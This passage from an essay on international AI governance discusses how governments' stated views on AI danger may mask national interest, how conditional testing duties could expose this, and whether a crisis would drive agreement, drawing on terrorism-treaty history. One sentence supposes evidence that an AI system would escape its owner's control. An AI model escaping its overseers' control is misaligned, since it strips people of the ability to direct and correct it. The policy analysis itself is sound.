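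Stated beliefs can also hide interests. A government may call the danger speculative because its companies are ahead, or exaggerate it because they are behind. Negotiators could test for this by proposing a duty that would begin only once independent testers found a capability that everybody agreed would be dangerous. A government that sincerely thought the capability was decades away would expect to give up very little by signing. If it still refused, it would probably be objecting to the duty itself or to letting outsiders test its models.

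Better evidence might make agreement harder. If tests convinced every government that an AI system could disable a rival's power grid, governments would have more reason both to fear such systems and to want one, as they did with nuclear weapons. Evidence that a system would escape its owner's control should be easier to act on, since no government benefits from a weapon it can't direct. But each government may believe that its own engineers could control the system.

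Governments may also wait for a disaster to settle the matter. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from doing nothing is too great to ignore. The terrorism record partly supports this. The attacks of 2001 quickly led to resolution 1373 but not to a definition of terrorism, and the committee that met after the Munich killings of 1972 didn't agree on one either. A disaster involving AI could likewise lead governments to accept new duties within weeks but leave them as divided as before over which systems those duties covered.
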